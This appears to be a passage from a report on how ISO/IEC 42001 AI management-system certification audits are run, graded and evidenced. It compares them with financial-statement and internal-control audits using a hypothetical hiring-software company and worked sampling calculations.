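If the hiring-software company's procedure required an age comparison before every release and the company had no record of one for any of its last six releases, that would be a major nonconformity. The control would exist only in the written procedure, and the company would have no basis for believing that its models meet its own threshold. If the company had run and passed the test for all six releases but one record lacked the name of the person who approved the release, that would be a minor nonconformity.

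Many cases are harder to grade. If two of the six releases had no test, one auditor might see an isolated lapse, and another might conclude that the control does not work. The grade matters to the client because a major nonconformity delays the certificate and a minor one usually doesn't.

The client has to analyse the cause of each nonconformity and propose a correction and a corrective action. The correction deals with the case at hand, for example by running the missing tests. The corrective action deals with the cause, perhaps by changing the release software to block untested models. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to review and accept the client's plan before it grants the certificate. For a major one, it must verify that the client has carried out the correction and corrective action.

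The certification body has six months from the last day of stage 2 to verify the corrective actions. If it cannot, it must conduct another stage 2 before it can recommend certification. In the timetable above, stage 2 ends on 29 April 2027, so the limit is 29 October. The client has to finish well before that date. If it introduces the new release check in October and has no release planned that month, it may have no record to show that the check works. The time spent evaluating corrective actions is added to the normal audit time, so a client with several nonconformities should expect a larger bill.

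### The decision

The auditors only recommend whether to grant the certificate. Somebody who took no part in the audit must make the decision, after a review of the report, the nonconformities and the client's response. The reviewer must meet the same education and experience requirements as an auditor. The person who makes the decision can have more general knowledge if somebody else did the review.

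This review is a useful check on an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or has missed an obvious gap in the report. But the reviewer works for the same certification body, which the client pays, and relies largely on what the auditors wrote down. A reviewer is therefore much more likely to notice that a finding lacks evidence than to notice a problem the auditors never found.

The certification body made its decision on Auditdata a week after the last day on site. The auditors must therefore have found no major nonconformities, or the company must have corrected any they found and the certification body verified the corrections within days.

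### Surveillance and renewal

The certification body must conduct a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year except the year of renewal, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months. At each surveillance audit, the auditors look at internal audits and management reviews, the response to earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards objectives, day-to-day control of operations, and any changes. They also check how the client advertises its certificate. According to Sigman, auditors concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and examine only a sample of the Annex A controls.

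Auditing and deciding are less separate in these years. If the team leader's conclusion is positive, the certification body can keep the certificate in force without another independent review. The team leader must refer the case to someone else only if there is a major nonconformity or another problem that could lead to suspension or withdrawal. An auditor who overlooks a serious problem, or grades it as minor, can therefore prevent the review that might have caught the mistake. The certification body must monitor its auditors' reports, which reduces this risk.

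Between audits, the client must report without delay any significant changes, including new owners, changes in key staff, a different scope, and major changes to the management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not list a new AI model among its examples. The hiring-software company could replace its ranking model three times in a year, follow its release procedure each time, and reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The auditors would then learn of the new models at the next surveillance audit.

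The renewal audit covers all the requirements again and takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires. The auditors also review how the management system has performed since the last full audit. They may need to repeat stage 1 if the system, the company or the law has changed significantly. If the certification body has not finished the audit or verified the correction of a major nonconformity by the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After that, the client needs at least a new stage 2.

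### Suspension and withdrawal

A certification body must suspend a certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, refuses to allow audits on time, or asks for a suspension. The certificate is then temporarily invalid, in most cases for no more than the six months that a suspension should last. If the client solves the problem, the certification body restores the certificate. Otherwise, it withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. If the hiring-software company managed its ranking model well but repeatedly ignored its procedures for a second product, it could lose certification for only that product.

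When a surveillance audit finds a major nonconformity, LRQA arranges a special visit, normally within three months, to follow up the corrective action. It treats this visit as the first phase of its suspension process, but the finding does not lead to immediate suspension. A buyer who checks the certificate during those months could find it valid even though the auditors have found a serious failure.

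Certification bodies can also audit a client at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or a change, or to follow up a suspension. An outsider who believes a certified company is ignoring its procedures can complain to the certification body, which must consider what the complaint shows about the management system. A client that disagrees with a decision can appeal, and the people handling the appeal must not have taken part in the audit or the decision.

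### What outsiders are told

The certification body must publish a description of its audit process, its rules for granting and withdrawing certificates, and its policy on impartiality. It must also disclose a certificate's status and scope on request, so an outsider can find out that a certificate is suspended, but the certification body does not have to explain why.

Almost everything else is confidential. The certification body needs the client's written consent to tell a third party who the auditors were, how many days they spent, how many nonconformities they found, how serious these were, or what the client did about them. Even after a complaint, the certification body decides with the client and the complainant whether to make the outcome public. LRQA shares the contents of its reports only with the client's permission or where the accreditation body requires it.

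Confidentiality makes companies more willing to show auditors their source code and failed tests, because competitors can't read about them. But it also means that a company with no nonconformities receives the same certificate as one that only just corrected a major nonconformity in time. AWS and Microsoft chose to announce that their audits had no findings, and a company with a worse result can keep quiet.

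The certification body owns the audit report, but the client receives a copy. A buyer can ask the supplier for it under a confidentiality agreement, along with the list of nonconformities and the corrective actions. The buyer may also want to ask how many auditor days the certification body calculated and what headcount it used. If a supplier has 300 people working on AI but the audit time was based on 40, the supplier should have to explain the difference.

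## Gathering evidence that can be believed

The auditors of the hiring-software company have about ten hours to examine everything it does to develop, test and release its models. They can't read every record in that time, so the credibility of their evidence depends largely on which information they ask for, where it comes from and how they check it.

### How information becomes evidence

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as reproduced by NABCB, auditors obtain information by appropriate sampling and then verify it. Only verified information counts as audit evidence, whether it comes from interviews, observation, records or any other method. For example, a data scientist's account of the age comparison is only information until the auditor has checked it against the records of several releases.

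The clause on evidence leaves the details to the auditor. It sets no sample size, does not rank the methods, and gives no test for deciding when the auditor has verified a statement. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the client that they worked from a sample and that this introduces some uncertainty. The written report must also include a disclaimer about sampling. Neither rule requires them to estimate the uncertainty.

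Auditors now do more of this work by video. BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) presents the new edition of ISO 19011 as a response to the shift towards remote and hybrid audits. An auditor watching a shared screen sees only the windows the client opens, so it makes sense to ask for the underlying log as well.

Financial auditors have much more detailed rules on evidence. These rules don't bind an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, but most of the reasoning still applies, because both kinds of auditor have to judge records that the client made and controls. The main international text is ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Ireland's supervisor of auditors, IAASA, publishes a national edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023). The equivalent for American listed companies is *AS 1105*, from the Public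 Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their auditors.

### Enough evidence, of the right kind

Under both standards, the auditor judges whether there is enough evidence (sufficiency) and whether it is good enough (appropriateness). The amount needed depends on the risk and on the quality of the evidence. An auditor needs more for a model that ranks job applicants than for one that sorts internal emails, and less if each item is strong. More evidence does not make up for poor quality. Twenty screenshots from the same client folder share the same weakness, so they add little to what the first one shows.

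Appropriate evidence has to be relevant and reliable. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the auditor's question. The PCAOB ties relevance to the test's design, its timing, and the level of detail. A report on the hiring model's overall accuracy fails on detail if the question is how the model treats applicants over fifty. An age comparison run on version 3.1 fails on timing if the company released version 3.2. Evidence on one point also can't replace evidence on another. Counting the stock in a warehouse shows a financial auditor that it exists, but not what it is worth. A signed release form is relevant to whether somebody approved the model, but barely relevant to whether the model is fair.

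The reliability of audit evidence depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it. IAASA lists some generalisations. Evidence from independent outside sources is usually more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over how staff make and keep them. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they hear about, documents are more reliable than spoken statements, and originals are more reliable than copies. All of these generalisations have exceptions. For example, an outside testing laboratory is independent, but its report is weak evidence if the laboratory doesn't understand hiring.

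An auditor can be more confident when different kinds of evidence agree. If they conflict, the auditor has to resolve the conflict and consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. Suppose an engineer says that the release software blocks every untested model, but the log shows two manual overrides in June. The auditor should find out who made the overrides and why, and should also be more careful with the engineer's other answers. A refusal can also be evidence. ISA 500 gives the example of managers who decline to confirm something in writing.

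### Five pieces of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on auditing a company's internal controls, ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking people produces the least, followed by watching them work, inspecting documents, and reperformance, which means independently carrying out the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The table applies this reasoning to the claim that the hiring-software company compares age groups before each release.

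| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness | How to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager says the team always does it | The manager knows the rule | The manager may be mistaken or may want to pass the audit | Ask the people who run the test, separately |
| A written policy requires it | The company has adopted the rule | People may not follow it | Check releases made since the policy took effect |
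| The client supplies a screenshot of a passed test | Somebody had this image on a screen | The client chose it, and could have cropped or edited it | Open the same record in the original system |
| The auditor extracts the test log | The system recorded these tests at these times | The log may be incomplete, or staff may be able to edit it | Check who can change it, and compare it with a second system |
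| The auditor reruns the comparison | This model gives this result on this test | A rerun today doesn't show that the company ran the test before release | Combine it with the log |

The ranking of evidence depends on the question the auditor is asking. A policy is the best evidence of what a company requires of its staff, but poor evidence of what they do. Rerunning a test gives excellent evidence that the company reported its result correctly, but no evidence that the test is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. Many language models give different answers to the same question, so the auditor and client should agree before the rerun how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result.

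Many companies hire outside specialists to test their models. Financial auditors call such a specialist a "management's expert" and must evaluate the expert before using the report. IAASA requires auditors to assess the expert's competence and objectivity to the extent that the work's importance warrants, understand the work, and decide whether it supports the point in question. The PCAOB adds checks on the data, significant assumptions and methods. For an outside bias test, an AI auditor could ask who chose the test applicants, whether the client could stop the testing firm from reporting a bad result, and which version of the model the firm tested. If the client's own data team did the testing, nothing in ISA 500 supports treating the team as more objective than other employees.

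### Sound design and operating effectiveness

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because nobody carried it out. Under PCAOB rules, the auditor tests design by checking whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. The auditor tests operating effectiveness by checking whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has that competence and authority.

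Suppose the hiring-software company requires a safety sign-off before each release. If the person who signs off is the engineer who built the model, and whose bonus depends on the launch date, the design is weak even if every form is complete. The design is also weak if the age comparison uses only a dozen older applicants, because shortlisting one more or one fewer would change the result a great deal. If the design is good but the company released four models in August without any sign-off, the control failed in operation.

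A walkthrough is a good way to test a control's design. In a financial audit, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's accounts, using the same documents and systems as the staff and questioning them at each step. An AI auditor can follow one release in the same way, from the first code change to the version customers use. This often exposes gaps that don't appear in the written procedure, such as a sign-off that comes after the model has gone live for some customers.

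Operation is harder to test because it happens over time. Watching a reviewer sign off a model shows what the reviewer did that day, and people tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching. Testing over a longer period produces more evidence, but a company that introduced its sign-off six weeks before stage 2 may have only two or three releases to show. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't set a minimum period.

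Automated controls need a different approach. If the release software blocks every model that hasn't passed its test, checking one blocked release may be enough to show that the control works. The auditor should then spend the remaining time checking who can switch it off, who can edit the rule, and whether anyone did either during the year.

A control can be effective without being perfect. The PCAOB accepts some deviations, meaning cases in which staff did not follow the control, because no system of control gives absolute assurance. It also notes that auditors usually need less evidence to show that a control doesn't work than to show that it does. An auditor who finds six sign-offs complete, for example, still can't be sure that the others are.

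### What a sample can show

How much room depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the hiring-software company released 40 models or new versions last year, and four of them lacked a safety sign-off. The auditor doesn't know this and picks eight releases at random. To miss the problem, the auditor has to draw all eight from the 36 releases that have a sign-off. The chance is the number of ways to choose 8 from 36, divided by the number of ways to choose 8 from 40:

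C(36,8) / C(40,8) = (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

If four of 40 releases broke a rule, an auditor who checks eight at random has a 39% chance of missing all four, even if each check is correct. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check 21. With so few releases, it may be easier to check them all.

For a large population, such as the thousands of decisions that reviewers make on a model's output, there is a simpler formula. If a share p of the items fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in a random sample of n items is:

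1 − (1 − p)^n

| Items sampled | If 1% fail | If 5% fail | If 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 57% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% | 93% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |

Population size hardly matters once the population is large. A sample of 59 works about as well for 500,000 decisions as for 5,000.

By the same formula, a small sample rules out little even when every item passes. If eight items from a large population all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 31%. If 25 items all pass, that limit falls to about 11%.

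Financial auditors start from the failure rate they are willing to tolerate. In an example in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, that rate is 5%. If the auditor finds no failures in 60 items, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would still contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

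Samples of that size are hard to fit into a certification audit. At 15 minutes per release file, 59 files would take almost 15 hours, which is more than the auditors have for development, testing and release together. Eight files would take two hours. A certification auditor can still learn a lot from reading eight files closely, but eight clean files are weak evidence for a claim about every release.

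The reasons for failures matter as well as the number. A sign-off that someone forgot during a holiday is different from one that a manager skipped because the model had failed its test. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count a selected release as a failure if the client can't find its file. Replacing it with another release would be a mistake, because missing files may well be the ones with something wrong.

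### What breaks the arithmetic

These calculations assume that the auditor draws at random from a complete list of genuine records. In practice, several things can go wrong.

The release register may be incomplete. Suppose engineers also pushed six urgent fixes to customers without entering them in the register, and none had a sign-off. The true failure rate is then 10 in 46, or 22%, but no sample from the register, however large, can include those six. The PCAOB describes the same problem in accounting, where an auditor can't find missing sales by sampling the recorded ones. The remedy is to start from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. For AI releases, this could be the deployment log, which records each version that goes live, or the cloud provider's record of what ran on its servers.

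A sample can mislead the auditor if the client chooses it. A client with 36 good files out of 40 can easily supply eight good ones, even without meaning to deceive, because a helpful engineer who is asked for "a few examples" may send the tidiest. The auditor should choose the files and ask to receive them the same day, so that nobody has time to fill in missing parts.

Auditors may also have good reasons to pick particular items, such as a release made the night before a big customer's deadline. This is often the quickest way to find problems, but IAASA warns that the results can't be used to draw conclusions about the items left out. It is sensible to draw some releases at random, add a few suspicious ones, and keep the two sets of results separate.

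Staff may have created records just for the audit. If somebody fills in the four missing sign-offs a week before the auditors arrive, even a check of all 40 releases will show no gap. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires them to change or add procedures if something suggests that a document isn't genuine. Signs that records were created later include forms with identical wording, several files created within the same hour, and an approver who hadn't yet joined the company on the sign-off date. Emails and chat messages from the time of the release are harder to fake afterwards than a form.

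Failures may also cluster. Suppose the company made four releases in each of ten months, and all four failures happened in August, when the usual reviewer was away. If the auditor draws eight releases at random from the whole year, the chance of missing all the failures is still 39%. But auditors often save time by picking two months and reading everything in them. That is also eight files, but it finds the failures only if one of the months is August, so the chance of missing them is 80%, or 100% if the audit stops at the end of July.

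Finally, an auditor can open the right file and fail to see what is wrong with it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. An auditor who doesn't realise that a dozen older applicants are too few for a useful comparison could read all 40 files and find nothing wrong.

### Following one claim to its source and back

Suppose the company tells its auditor that "every high-risk model is evaluated before release". The auditor could check the claim as follows, with the type of check in brackets.

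1. Establish what the words mean. The auditor reads the procedure and asks the head of data science what counts as high-risk, as an evaluation and as a release (inspection and inquiry). If replacing the underlying language model doesn't count as a release, the claim leaves out one of the largest changes the company can make.
2. Build a complete list. The auditor extracts a year of deployments from the deployment log and compares them with the release register (reconciliation). If the log has 46 and the register has 40, the company has six to explain.
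3. Test the risk ratings. The auditor takes some models rated low-risk and applies the company's criteria again (reperformance). Otherwise a team could avoid an evaluation simply by giving its model a lower rating.
4. Select the releases at random from the 46, and keep a note of the method so that a colleague can repeat it (sampling).
5. Open each evaluation record in the system where staff created it, and check that it identifies the same model version as the deployment log (inspection). Version names are easy to reuse, so a digital fingerprint of the model file is better.
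6. Compare the times of the evaluation, the sign-off and the deployment, preferably from separate systems (inspection). An evaluation dated the day after deployment contradicts the claim.
7. Work out the result again from the raw output (recalculation). If the model shortlisted 184 of 1,000 older applicants and 200 of 1,000 younger ones, the ratio is 0.92, which is above the company's 90% threshold.
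8. Run at least one evaluation again on the stored model and test data (reperformance). If the company has kept neither, the auditor cannot check the result in this way.

The auditor then works in the opposite direction, starting with models that customers are using and looking for the evaluation of each one. With the client's consent, the auditor could ask a customer to state in writing which version it received and when. Financial auditors call this external confirmation, and it is valuable because the answer comes directly from someone outside the company.

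The auditor needs to trace from the records to the live models to check that the records are accurate, and from the live models back to the records to check that none are missing. The auditor should also look for failed evaluations. A register with 40 passes and no failures may reflect careful work, but it may also mean that staff repeat a test until the model passes and record only the last result. The auditor can check the test log for repeated runs.

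The full exercise might take two days for one claim, so a certification auditor will usually do only part of it. The second step is probably the last one to drop, because the later steps depend on a complete list.

### When the client withholds information

Some of these steps require source code, raw data or records that the client may have declared too sensitive to show. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body decides before the audit whether it can audit adequately without them. The certification body and the client must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information, and include those safeguards in the certification agreement.

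The effect of withholding evidence from an auditor depends on the material. An auditor can often manage without source code, for instance by watching whether the release software blocks an untested model. Managing without raw data is harder, because the auditor needs it to check that the test set contains enough older applicants and to recalculate the result. Reading selected files on the client's premises, without taking copies, may be enough. Records of how the client's controls worked have almost no substitute, because they are the main evidence of whether the controls operated.

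In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the developers of the most capable models. Their suggestions for protecting sensitive material include letting a few members of the audit team see it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share. An auditor who relied on the AI system's summary would also need a reason to trust it, particularly if the client supplied the system.

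A client may also agree to give access and then refuse during stage 2. If the auditors can no longer meet the audit's objectives, the team leader must report this to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. They can then change the plan or the scope, or end the audit.

Outsiders learn much less about limits on the auditor's evidence from an AI management-system audit than from a financial audit. Under ISA 500, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence about information from an outside source, and has no alternative, may have a limitation on scope. The auditor must then consider whether to modify the published opinion. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no equivalent of a modified opinion, and it doesn't have to list withheld information. If a certification body decided it didn't need to see the training data, the certificate would look the same as one from an audit with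 full access. A buyer should ask the supplier what it withheld and how the auditors dealt with it.

### Automated collection and tamper-evident logs

Software can now collect much of this evidence. A typical program connects to the client's code store, cloud account and staff directory, and checks them against a list of rules every day. It could compare every deployment with the register and flag any without a sign-off. In the example of 40 releases, it would find all four failures and remove the sampling problem. The PCAOB lists automation as one situation in which auditors might test a whole population.

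A program that gathers audit evidence covers only the systems the client has connected, so it misses a model running in a forgotten cloud account. It can check that a sign-off field contains a name, but not whether that person read the evaluation. The client usually controls the program's settings too. An auditor should therefore treat its output as information from the client, find out who can change the rules, and compare some results with the original systems.

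A new American rule covers information that companies receive electronically from outsiders and pass on to their auditors, who may be tempted to treat it as independent. Under a paragraph added to AS 1105, auditors must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test whether the company altered it, or test the controls that would prevent this. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). The same caution makes sense for an AI audit, because a client that passes on a cloud provider's usage report as a spreadsheet could have deleted rows first.

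Tamper-evident logs make later changes easier to detect. In a common design, a program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each log entry and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters an evaluation result, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry. The auditor can recompute the hashes to find where they stop matching.

This protects an entry only after the system has written it. If an engineer records a test that never took place, the log will preserve the false entry. A log also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. And a client that controls the whole log could change the March result and recompute every later hash. To prevent this, the client has to lodge the latest hash regularly with an outside party, such as the certification body. The auditor can then check that the current log still produces the lodged hashes.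 An auditor who first sees the log in April 2027 can't use this check for 2026 unless an outside party has held the hashes since 2026.

The international rules on audit evidence do not yet fully cover digital records. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500 with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

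Brundage and colleagues would go much further for frontier AI. They point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They propose periodic in-depth audits of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met. By comparison, an ISO/IEC 42001 client may go a year between audits.

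Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, which differ partly in how far the auditor relies on what the company says. The first corresponds to the best current practice in AI. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they judge that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. An auditor with ten hours and the client's own logs should therefore be cautious about claiming to rule out such deception.

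## Comparison with financial audits

Financial auditors also work mostly from records the client made, but they can check the result as well as the process. If the accounts show $12.4 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. They also answer to a regulator that reads their files, and investors can sue them in court.

The table briefly answers the six questions for comparing audits. It includes the audit of internal control, which larger American listed companies must have alongside the audit of their accounts.

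| Question | Audit of financial statements | Audit of internal control | ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor examine? | The figures and notes in the accounts | The procedures that keep the accounts right | The AI management system |
| Against what criteria? | Accounting rules the company did not write | A recognised control framework | The standard and the client's own procedures and limits |
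| On what evidence? | Records, recalculation, stock counts, replies from banks and customers | Tests of controls, plus any errors found in the accounts | Documents, interviews, observation, samples of records |
| With what confidence? | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance, as of the year-end | No stated level |
| Who pays and who supervises? | The company pays; a regulator inspects | The same | The client pays; an accreditation body supervises, if the certifier has sought accreditation |
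| What follows from failure? | A published adverse opinion, which US regulators generally won't accept | A published adverse opinion, but the shares go on trading | No certificate, and the reasons stay confidential |

### Assertions and direct tests

A company makes several claims in each line of its accounts. Auditors call these claims assertions, and the PCAOB lists five kinds. If a company reports that customers owe it $30 million, it asserts that the debts exist, that none are left out, that $30 million is the right value given who is likely to pay, that the company has the right to the money, and that the accounts describe the debts properly.

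To check a bank balance, the auditor writes to the bank, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The PCAOB has a separate standard for these confirmations, AS 2310. If the company's books show $12.4 million, the bank reports $9.1 million, and no payments in transit explain the gap, the accounts are wrong by $3.3 million, however well the company documented its monthly reconciliations.

The hiring-software company's statement that its latest model has a shortlisting ratio of 0.92 also contains several assertions. An auditor can check most of them against the company's logs. Valuation is harder to check because no outside party holds the true figure for how the model treats older applicants, as a bank does for a company's cash balance.

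### How large an error matters

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, financial auditors plan their work to find material errors, not every error. The standard uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought that it significantly changed the overall picture. The auditor must express this threshold as an amount of money before deciding how much to test.

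For a company with a pre-tax profit of $40 million, an auditor might treat errors as material if they total more than $2 million, using the common rule of thumb of 5% of pre-tax profit. Because small errors add up, the auditor also sets a lower limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement, at perhaps $1.4 million. The auditor then finds that the company recorded $900,000 of sales too early, left out $700,000 of warranty costs, and overvalued its stock by $600,000. Each error is below both limits, but together they overstate profit by $2.2 million, which is material. If the company corrects the sales figure, the overstatement falls to $1.3 million, and the auditor may be able to accept the accounts.

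The 5% rule is only a starting point. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) used PCAOB data on the amounts auditors actually used and found that these did not simply follow from such rules. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson) examined companies' correspondence with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In most of the cases reviewed, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings. Amounts below 5% can also be material because of what they concern, such as a deal with a director's own firm.

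Materiality leaves plenty of room for argument, but the two sides are arguing about a known error in dollars, and an outsider who sees the figures can judge who has the better case.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Materiality determines how large an error the auditor is looking for, and the level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is of having found any that large. With reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem unusual, and gives a negative conclusion, that they have seen nothing to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. Reviews of quarterly accounts usually give limited assurance.

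Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage, but a reader can tell which one an accountant has given. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no equivalent wording. Adding it would be hard because "reasonable assurance" has to be about something specific. A certification body could say that it was highly confident it had found any major nonconformity, but that confidence would be about the management system, not the model.

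### What could serve as the measure of error for AI

Accountants can use materiality because rules written by others define the correct figure, all errors are measured in the same unit, and the limit is tied to a particular reader's decision. AI systems mostly lack these conditions. A qualified applicant ranked too low, a leaked home address and an invented reference are all errors, but they can't be added up because they share no unit. Experts also disagree about what counts as a correct output, particularly on fairness.

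AI audits can probably come closest to financial audits by using narrow measures for narrow systems. For hiring software, a buyer and a supplier could agree on a minimum ratio between the shortlisting rates of different age groups, and on which applicants to measure it. An auditor could then measure the ratio independently, and a result of 0.70, if below the agreed minimum, would count as an error just as a missing $3.3 million does in a financial audit.

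The auditor would also have to deal with sampling error, which a bank balance doesn't have. The hiring company's ratio of 0.92 came from shortlisting 184 of 1,000 older applicants and 200 of 1,000 younger ones. If the two groups are independent random samples, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(0.816/184 + 0.800/200) ≈ 0.092

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 1.10. The test is therefore consistent with a model that fails badly and with one that slightly favours older applicants. To show with the same confidence that a measured 0.92 is really above the company's limit of 0.90, the company would need about 67,000 applicants in each group. If the measured ratio were 1.00, fewer than 3,000 in each group would do. Running the same applications twice with only the applicant's age changed would need far fewer, but it answers a narrower question, because real older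 applicants differ from younger ones in more than the date of birth.

Someone also has to choose whose decision the limit refers to. In accounting, it is the investor's. An employer might accept a ratio of 0.85 that a rejected applicant would not. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice to the supplier. For a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, a single measure seems unachievable, and the most one could do is agree on limits for specific failures.

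### Auditing internal control, the closest parallel

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal control over financial reporting every year. Section 404(b) requires the auditor of a larger company to give an opinion on these controls too, under the PCAOB's standard AS 2201.

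Among financial audits, the audit of internal control over financial reporting is the most similar to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the auditor examines a process. But the auditor starts from the accounts, asking what could go wrong in each significant figure and then looking for the controls that should prevent it. The auditor applies the same materiality threshold as in the audit of the accounts and need not test a control whose failure couldn't lead to a material error.

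The auditor looks for material weaknesses in a company's controls. A company has one if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in time. The auditor can't call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness, whether or not an error has happened yet. If the auditor finds a material error in the accounts that the controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats it as an indicator of a material weakness. Any fraud by senior managers is also an indicator, however small the amount.

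In a financial audit, the auditor might find that a finance manager approved every sale above $500,000, as required, and then discover that the company recorded a $3 million sale in December although the customer took delivery in February. The control failed even though the approvals were genuine. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would often stop after checking the approvals. If all 40 of the hiring company's releases have a passed test and a sign-off, the auditor would not normally discover that the true ratio is 0.70.

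AI audits could easily copy two other rules from financial auditing. Auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the client can't predict them, and they must withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the client restricts their work.

Researchers disagree about whether the internal-control audit is worth its cost. Section 404 first applied only to companies with at least $75 million of publicly traded shares, and Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies close to that threshold. It found that Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious but, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. The comparison covers the managers' assessment and the auditor's opinion together, so it can't separate their effects.

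In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay examined only the auditor's part of Section 404. They studied small companies that were exempt from this part between 2007 and 2014, and estimated how many had reported effective controls despite having material weaknesses. The exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees. The study estimates that companies lost $719 million in earnings because they left weaknesses unrepaired. It also estimates a $935 million fall in share values that investors would have seen sooner without the exemption. This fall is partly a transfer between buyers and sellers of shares, and both figures depend on a statistical estimate of unreported weaknesses. Even so, the estimated lost earnings alone exceed the saved fees, which favours the audit and suggests that managers miss or conceal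 many weaknesses when no outsider checks.

The requirement may soon cover far fewer companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit it to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly traded shares for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that 80.8% of companies would be exempt, though these account for only 6.5% of the value of traded shares. About a quarter of all companies would be newly exempt.

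### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation whose rules and budget need the SEC's approval. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the others at least every three years. Its inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week on each audit they select, according to Aobdia, an accounting researcher. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a fee, so it does not depend on the audit firms for its income, whereas an accreditation body gets its income largely from fees paid by the certification bodies it assesses.

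The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits listed companies. The most quoted number is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates that the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
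|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

For the first four firms together, the 2025 rate was 8%, or about 20 of 256 audits. In those cases, the PCAOB believed that the firm had signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The accounts themselves may still have been right, since an auditor can skip a test on a figure that happens to be correct. The rate also can't be applied to all of the firms' audits, because the PCAOB picks most audits for their risk and only some at random. Rates can be much higher for smaller firms and other kinds of audit. The PCAOB found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

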